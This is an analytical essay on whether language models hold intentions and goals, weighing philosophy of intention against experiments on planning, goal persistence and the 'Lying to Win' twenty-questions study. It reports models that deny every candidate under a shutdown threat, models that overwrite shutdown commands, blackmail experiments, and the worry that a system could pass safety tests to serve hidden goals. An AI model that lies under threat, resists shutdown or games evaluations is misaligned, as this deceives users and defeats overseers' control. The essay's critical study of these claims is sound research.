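A person can want to do something without having settled on doing it. *A Hybrid View of Commitment* (Alonso, 2024) gives the example of someone who wants to see the latest Scorsese film tonight and knows where to see it, but reads a novel instead.

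Aiming at a target isn't enough for an intention either. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, imagines someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. The player knows that the games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, but trying for both improves the odds of hitting one. Bratman argues that a player who hits the first target does so intentionally without having intended to hit it. The player was trying equally hard for the second target, so intending to hit one would have meant also intending to hit the other. It's irrational to intend two things you know can't both happen, but the player acted reasonably.

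At the line break, Claude 3.5 Haiku has active features for both "rabbit" and "habit", which looks more like trying for two targets than like intending to write "rabbit". An intention to end on some rhyme for "grab it" would fit better, and the two words would be alternative ways of carrying it out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a view, inspired by Elizabeth Anscombe, that intending to do something is already being on the way to doing it, rather than having a mental state behind the action. On that view, an early representation of "rabbit" would matter less than how the rest of the line unfolds.

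### Blocking the path

If an ending is a goal, a model should try another path to it when one is blocked. Suppressing "rabbit" removes the plan and leaves the path open, so it doesn't test this. A better test would leave the state at the line break unchanged and force the line to begin "His hunger was like an". A model whose goal was "rabbit" could still write "an angry rabbit", while one whose goal was only to rhyme might write "an old habit".

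The obstacle must leave the model some way to reach the planned ending. When Hanna and Ameisen forced the verb "are" into sentences that called for "is 1", they left no such way, because "are" made the planned answer ungrammatical.

The obstacle also shouldn't give the model a reason to change its aim. Alonso describes someone who doodles in a café for no particular reason and stops as soon as a pleasant neighbour walks in. The doodling was intentional, but almost any reason was enough to end it. A model might give up a secret object just as easily if it picked the object arbitrarily from a list, so dropping it under pressure wouldn't show that the model had never intended to keep it.

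An aim should also stop guiding behaviour once it has been achieved. In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) gave a formal theory of how artificial agents should behave, including when they should drop a goal. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) applies a related test by Ward and colleagues, in which a system counts as having intended an outcome if it behaves differently when that outcome is already certain. Suppose GPT-4 tells a user with a heart attack to call an ambulance. If it gives different advice when told that one is already on the way, it counts as having intended the user to call one. However, a model could pass by having learned what people usually say in each situation, so the test can't show what internal state produced the advice.

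### How long an aim lasts

The word "rabbit" matters for one line, while the aim of rhyming may last for a whole poem. A standard model carries nothing from one conversation to the next except its weights and any text that the system supplies again, so an aim that recurs across separate conversations must come from training or from repeated text. Activations at a single line break can't show that an aim recurs, so testing for this requires many different prompts.

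Some aims fall between these extremes and last for part of a task. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) drew on Bratman to define a goal as a state that is present before the action, allows different means in different settings, and lasts throughout the action. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B lists of two to four programming steps, such as checking a list of words for palindromes, and found 122 attention heads whose output carries information about the next step.

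The researchers inserted this output into a separate run of the model and asked which operation was being performed. The model's description matched about 60% of the time when the output came from the end of the previous line of code, and more than 90% of the time when it came from three tokens before the code for the step began. When they transplanted the output into a C++ program, the model carried out the same step there in up to 96% of cases. A Claude model judged the matches and gave credit for partial ones.

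The transfer to C++ suggests that the heads represent what to do separately from how to write it. But the user's list already named the next step, which made that step nearly certain. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the list, comparing it with the code so far and working out what remains, instead of carrying the step forward. Their proposal is supported by the finding that changing what the heads read from the list partway through a step could redirect the model to a different step.

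Such a model could still be committed in advance, like a Hangman host that arrives at "planet" again on every turn, but its aim would depend on instructions it can still read. Sen Sharma and colleagues also report that models of this size don't reliably persist when they meet an unexpected obstacle.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told GPT-OSS 20B to reach a goal square in a simulated grid with obstacles, moving one square at a time. Rotating the grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference to the model's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

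The door clearly made a difference to whether the model fetched the key, but some of the apparent planning may have been a tendency to move towards keys. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards it. Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can't show what an agent's goals are. An agent may fail because it lacks skill, or behave well because doing so serves some other goal.

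### Denying every candidate

In *Lying to Win* (March 2026), Marioriyad and colleagues judged whether models were deceptive from their behaviour alone. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B play twenty questions, choosing an object from a list of three to five. After some opening questions, the researchers forked the conversation and asked about a different candidate in each copy. If the model answered no in every copy, they counted the game as deceptive.

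All three conditions used the same rules. One added nothing to them, another added that the model would lose if the player got a yes to a question naming its object, and the last added a warning that if the model lost, it would be "immediately terminated and shut down".

| Model | No threat | Losing defined | Shutdown threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 1.28% | 26.72% |
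| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 0.32% | 42.00% |

Each percentage covers 300 games at temperature 0, one for each possible ordering of each of ten lists. Of these games, 120 use the same five planets in different orders, so the sample is less varied than 300 games with different lists would be. The rates also varied between lists. Under the shutdown threat, Qwen denied every candidate in 17% of games about vehicles but in five of the six games about cutlery.

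To conclude that the model was deceptive, one has to accept four premises:

1. Before the fork, the model had chosen one object, and the researchers asked about that object in one of the copies.
2. The choice stayed the same in every copy.
3. In the copy that named the chosen object, the model said no.
4. The model gave that false answer in order to mislead the player.

The model answered no in every copy, so the third premise follows from the first two. The first is plausible because the prompt required the model to write its selected object in a separate field on every turn. Marioriyad and colleagues copied the whole conversation at the fork, so an earlier choice should have remained in the text. Their example questions for fruit, such as whether people can eat it, also have the same answer for every fruit on the list, so they wouldn't have ruled out the chosen one.

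The second premise is the weak one. Marioriyad and colleagues argue that because the copies share a history, any difference between the answers must reflect the model's internal choice. But each copy ends with a different question, and the model writes its object again after reading that question. Their paper doesn't report whether the object stayed the same. The table shows two invented games that would both count as deceptive.

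| Question in the copy | Written object in game A | Written object in game B | Answer in both games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an apple? | Apple | Banana | No |
| Is it a banana? | Apple | Orange | No |
| Is it an orange? | Apple | Pear | No |
| Is it a pear? | Apple | Apple | No |

In game A, the model writes "apple" and then denies that its object is an apple. The correct answer is in its own text, so forgetting the choice is not a good explanation of the denial. This would support the first three premises. The fourth would still need evidence that the model denied the apple to mislead the player, rather than making an error that the threatening prompt made more likely. The model's written reasoning might help, although it can leave out what influenced the answer.

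In game B, every "no" is true of the object written beside it. The model has broken the rule against changing its object, but it hasn't lied about a fixed choice. It might still be cheating, since a player who swaps objects to avoid being caught also misleads the opponent. To show cheating, the researchers would need evidence that the model switched to avoid the question, because the new question might instead have prompted a new choice.

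Marioriyad and colleagues could check the second premise without another experiment by comparing the written objects in their existing transcripts. Until someone makes this comparison, the results don't establish that the models lied about a fixed choice.

The effect of the threat doesn't depend on that verdict. Without the threat, Qwen denied every candidate in none of its 300 games. When the prompt threatened a shutdown, it did so in 126 of 300, so a player could no longer rely on its answers to identify a single fixed object.

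The results also don't show that the models were trying to survive. They may have treated the threat as a sign that winning mattered a great deal. The condition that only defined losing can't rule this out, because it had no penalty. A useful control would add an equally serious penalty that doesn't affect the model, such as a charity losing its funding. If the denials were just as common, the threat to the model itself would not explain them. The blackmail experiments also suggest caution about survival motives, because removing sentences about self-preservation barely changed the outcome.

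### A network whose plans researchers could read

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) presents much more direct evidence of planning in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network, which isn't a language model, learned by reinforcement learning without a built-in planning procedure. It carries a memory from one move to the next, with a separate set of activations for each square of the board.

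For each square, the researchers trained a simple probe to predict whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another probe predicted how the network would next move onto the square. Both were far more accurate than similar probes given only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

The researchers then altered the network's plans. They designed 200 levels in which the network could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and it normally took the short one. At the squares on the short route, they added the probe's direction for "never". At the start of the long route, they added the direction for stepping onto it. In another 200 levels, they did the same for the route of a box. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network solved the level by the longer route.

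| Route altered | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random directions, across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 27.8% to 33.7% |
| A box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4.1% to 31.5% |

This shows that the representations guide the network's later moves. A single early change may not be enough, though, because the researchers repeated the "never" edit at every move. Cox and colleagues' steering of written answers had the same limitation. But the Sokoban edits specified a route, and the network followed it and solved the puzzle.

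In five example levels, Bush and colleagues also added a wall across a box's planned route after the first move. Over the next few moves, the decoded plan changed to a different route to the same target, as one would expect if the target were a goal.

When they instead removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in three of the five examples and stayed the same in two. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. That would resemble the way people resist reconsidering an intention, although the network may instead have failed to detect the change. These levels are all illustrations, so they don't show how often the network responds in each way.

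The network could change which box went to which target while keeping the aim of filling all the targets. When its early plan sent two boxes to the same target, for example, the network redirected one of them. The same aim appeared on boards with five or six boxes, although the network had trained on boards with four. The network even formed plans on boards with no player, where it couldn't move anything.

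The Sokoban network provides evidence on all three tests of a goal, within one game. The researchers had a large advantage over anyone studying a chatbot, because they knew what training had rewarded and could describe every possible plan square by square. Nobody has a comparable list of a chatbot's possible aims.

### The dispute over motives

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers attribute motives to AI systems too readily. Its main target is research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want. The paper compares this work with attempts to teach apes human language in the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers were excited when a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Herbert Terrace later documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers,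 and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the research on scheming, including a reliance on striking anecdotes and too few control conditions. They also object to calling a model deceptive just because it gives false information, arguing that deception requires the model to privately keep an accurate representation of the truth. In *Lying to Win*, the written object could provide some evidence of such a representation.

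Summerfield and colleagues also warn that an alarming story can make ordinary behaviour look sinister. A model told both to finish a task and to shut down may waver between the two, and researchers may report that it resists shutdown. A model may waver in the same way, without worrying anyone, when it is told to recommend one dessert but informed that another is better. They compare a model in a fictional scenario to an actor playing a gangster, because we learn little from the performance about what the actor would do elsewhere.

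The opposing argument is that harmful behavior matters whether or not the model has a goal. A blackmail victim suffers the same harm even if the model was only playing a part. Summerfield and colleagues accept that the ability to do harm creates a risk, but consider it a different order of risk if the model has no tendency to scheme, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do.

That reply works only if models comply. Summerfield and colleagues themselves mention a report that models sometimes overwrote a shutdown command even when explicitly told not to. If conflicting instructions caused this, as the dessert example suggests, the models may have had no wish to survive, but an operator still couldn't rely on an instruction to stop them.

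Summerfield and colleagues also reject the argument that weaker evidence of scheming should be enough because the consequences could be catastrophic. They are right that high stakes don't make a motive more likely, but high stakes can still justify precautions. An operator could avoid giving Qwen tasks where a threat might affect its answers, without first deciding whether it deceives anyone.

Motives still matter because they affect what a model is likely to do next. If Qwen denied its object to avoid being shut down, it should also try other ways to avoid a shutdown, including outside games. If it was only trying to win, changing the penalty should affect its behavior less than changing the rules. Experimenters can test these predictions. Arghal and colleagues also point out that watching only for harmful conduct can miss a system with harmful goals, because it might behave well during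 a safety test if passing serves those goals.
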